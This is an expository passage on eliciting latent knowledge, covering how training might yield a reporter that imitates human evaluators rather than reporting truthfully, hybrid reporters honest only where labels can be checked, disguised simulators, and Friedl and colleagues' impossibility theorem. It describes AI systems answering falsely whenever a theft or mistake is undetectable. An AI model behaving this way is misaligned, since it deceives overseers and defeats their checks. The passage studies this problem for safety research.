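Christiano and colleagues think many optimists implicitly reject this premise. These optimists expect that developers can limit themselves to training AI systems weak enough to supervise with techniques such as debate, and then use those systems to reach a safer position, for instance by solving alignment. Optimists who instead rely on the baseline can accept the premise, but they disagree with the pessimists about inductive bias.

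How accurate the process must be also depends on how the owner chooses plans. A process that is wrong about one plan in a billion might be good enough if the owner chose plans without regard to how they look. But, as with the set of five cameras, a search for good-looking plans can find the rare ones that the process gets wrong.

### Which reporter training finds

These results show that a simulator can fit the labels, but not that training will produce one. When the translator and the simulator fit the labels equally well, the odds between them depend on inductive bias, by Bayes' rule, as in the obvious cases. Those odds need not be even, although Astral Codex Ten describes an AI with perfect labels as having no reason to prefer the truth to what the questioner believes, so that it might as well "flip a coin". Bayes' rule also applies to labels from *L*′. If *z* determines the labels, *S*_L′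 predicts every one of them, so the labels can never improve the translator's odds against it.

A better labelling process can still help, because it changes which simulator the translator competes with. In Christiano's illustration, the translator takes 10,000 bits to specify and a simulator of ordinary people takes 1,000. The other figures in this table are made up.

| Labelling process | Bits to specify a simulator of it | Translator's advantage in bits |
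|---|---|---|
| Ordinary observer | 1,000 | −9,000 |
| Observer who checks every known trick | 1,050 | −8,950 |
| Panel with specialist knowledge and instruments | 12,000 | 2,000 |

In the last row, a preference for simplicity favours the translator even though no label distinguishes it from a simulator of the panel. The designers would therefore only need a labelling process that is harder to imitate than the predictor's knowledge is to translate. In Christiano and colleagues' worst case, the designers cannot get one, because the budget limits what the labellers know while the translator keeps growing with the predictor. Whether real networks behave like this is an empirical question.

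Any prediction about which reporter training will produce therefore has to rest on inductive bias. Someone who says that a dataset will produce an honest reporter has to explain why training would produce that rather than *S*_L′, and someone who predicts a simulator has to give a reason beyond its ability to fit the labels.

Christiano and colleagues concluded that designers probably need to use information about a reporter beyond its answers, and they considered penalties on complexity, computation and inconsistency. None of these worked in every case they could imagine. But although they had at first thought the core difficulty was finding any loss function that preferred the translator, by the end they were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty.

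### Reporters that are honest only where someone can check

A hybrid reporter answers truthfully wherever a correct label could exist and imitates people everywhere else. Let *C* be the set of cases that could enter the training data with correct labels, and let *L* be an ordinary observer. The hybrid computes

*H*(*z*, *q*) = *T*(*z*, *q*) for cases in *C*, and *S*_L(*z*, *q*) for all other cases.

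Any separating example the designers obtain must belong to *C*, so the hybrid answers it correctly. In the SmartVault, the hybrid would report every attack an operator could stage and every theft an inspector could discover. But it would still report that the diamond was safe after a theft nobody could detect.

A preference for simplicity counts against this hybrid reporter, because it contains a complete translator, a model of people and a test for deciding which to use. In Christiano's illustration it would take more than 11,000 bits, compared with 10,000 for the translator alone. Other pressures in training could still favour the hybrid, though on simplicity alone it might seem as contrived as the reporter that says "banana" in 2022.

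One of these is speed. Suppose that training rewards a reporter for reading as little of the predictor's computation as possible before it answers. An honest reporter would look for an argument that the diamond will be in the room. Christiano and colleagues describe a second reporter that stops as soon as it finds an argument either that the diamond will be there or that people will believe it is. Both kinds of argument lead to the right answer in training. But suppose a robber first rigs the camera to keep showing the diamond, and will steal it only if nobody can detect the theft. Once he has rigged the camera, it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, so the second reporter can answer "yes" without finding out whether he takes it.

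A reporter might also reason about how to get a low loss. Christiano and colleagues think a sufficiently powerful model would probably know whether a given case could have appeared in its training data. Reasoning about loss would lead such a reporter to answer correctly when the case could have appeared there, but would give it no reason to be honest otherwise.

Simulators can also be disguised. Some entries to the Alignment Research Center's contest proposed exposing a human simulator by adding prediction tasks to training, since a simulator should be useful for predicting people. The Center replied that an obfuscated simulator could do badly on those tasks, because its model of people could be so scrambled that unscrambling it would be harder than learning to predict people from scratch. So failure to find a usable model of people inside a reporter would not show that the reporter was a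 translator.

One entrant suggested that if training produces simulators more often than translators, the designers could train many reporters, test them on complicated inputs outside the training data, and look for the ones that behave unlike the rest. A commenter in a forum discussion of the contest replied that there are exponentially many ways to modify a simulator so that it behaves differently outside the training data. A cluster of reporters sharing one such modification could still be more likely than all the translators together.

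By Christiano's figures, a modification that takes 100 bits to describe reduces the simulator's advantage over the translator only from 9,000 bits to 8,900, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible descriptions of that length. An unusual reporter would therefore be much more likely to be a modified simulator than a translator. The entrant accepted the objection and concluded that a solution would have to build some preference into the network itself.

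### What the impossibility theorem proves

Friedl and colleagues turn a similar argument into theorems, using causal influence diagrams. These are Bayes nets that also include an AI's decisions and rewards as variables. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the AI knows the variable's value when it decides.

In one example, an AI judges whether a piece of code is correct and an engineer evaluates its judgement. Let *Y* be whether the code is correct, *D* the AI's answer and *E* the engineer's best guess. The reward, *U*, is 1 if *D* = *E* and 0 otherwise. Developers cannot base a reward directly on something they do not observe, so if *Y* is latent for them, the diagram has no arrow from *Y* to *U*. *Y* can then affect *U* only through the evidence that reaches the engineer.

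Friedl and colleagues define an answer *D* = *y* as truthful if *Y* = *y*. It is honest if *y* is the most probable value of *Y* according to the AI's own model of the world, *M*^A, given what the AI observes, *o*. That is, for every alternative value *ŷ*,

*P*_{M^A}(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ *P*_{M^A}(*Y* = *ŷ* | *o*).

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference between honesty and truthfulness with a football referee who relies on linesmen to tell him whether a player is offside. If the linesmen are right 99 per cent of the time and he passes on one of their mistakes, his call is honest but not truthful. If he wrongly believes that they have taken bribes and overrules a correct report, his call is also honest but untruthful, this time because his model of the world is wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations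 settle the answer. The proof covers almost all environments in which the best decision depends on the state of the world and the agent's decision affects only its reward.

Their theorem about faulty evaluators uses the idea of a learnable mistake. The evaluator makes one if, given what the AI observes, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth:

arg max_y *P*(*E* = *y* | *o*) ≠ arg max_y *P*(*Y* = *y* | *o*).

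This happens in the lower two rows of the table about the fake diamond. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. "Robustly capable" means adopting the best possible policy for earning the reward, here on all the training distributions. The theorem's proof is essentially the proof that *S*_L has the lowest error, applied to a case where the translator does worse. The theorem does not cover networks that fall short of the best possible policy. In OpenAI's experiments with weak supervisors, many students outperformed the supervisors whose mistakes they trained on.

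The theorem that gives the paper its title concerns evaluators who make no mistakes during training. It has these conditions:

- The reward corresponds to the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but does make them on some other distribution.
- The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions.

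The proof compares two goals, giving the most probable true answer and giving the evaluator's answer. The same policies are best for both goals throughout training, but the goals require different answers on the distribution where the evaluator goes wrong. An agent that simulates the evaluator and gives the evaluator's answer everywhere is therefore robustly capable in training, so an indifferent strategy may produce it instead of an honest agent.

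Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, the training algorithm may output either. They assume that the strategy is indifferent between the honest agent and the simulator, and it follows almost immediately that training may produce the simulator. The paper's abstract omits this assumption and extends the result to every strategy based only on feedback about behaviour, which the theorem does not establish. Two strategies can give the same feedback but use different networks or training algorithms, and if developers knew that one of these strategies favoured honest agents, that strategy would not be indifferent.

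The theorem therefore proves no more about which reporter training will find than the informal argument does. It does not show how likely training is to find the simulator, and it does not rule out a strategy with a suitable inductive bias.

The theorem makes the argument more precise and shows that it requires few conditions. The evaluator does not have to be human. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables and that the evaluator reasons with a correct model of it. A simulator is therefore possible even without mismatched concepts or poor reasoning, as long as the evaluator lacks some of the evidence. The lemma behind the theorem applies to any two goals that agree in training and differ elsewhere, so it also covers hybrid reporters.

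Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work could use interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings, to provide feedback. Christiano and colleagues expect a version of the same difficulty with these methods. If a concept such as "diamond" corresponds to a very complicated function of the predictor's internal state, researchers may find several functions that seem to match it, and will need a way to tell whether each one tracks the diamond or what people would believe about it.
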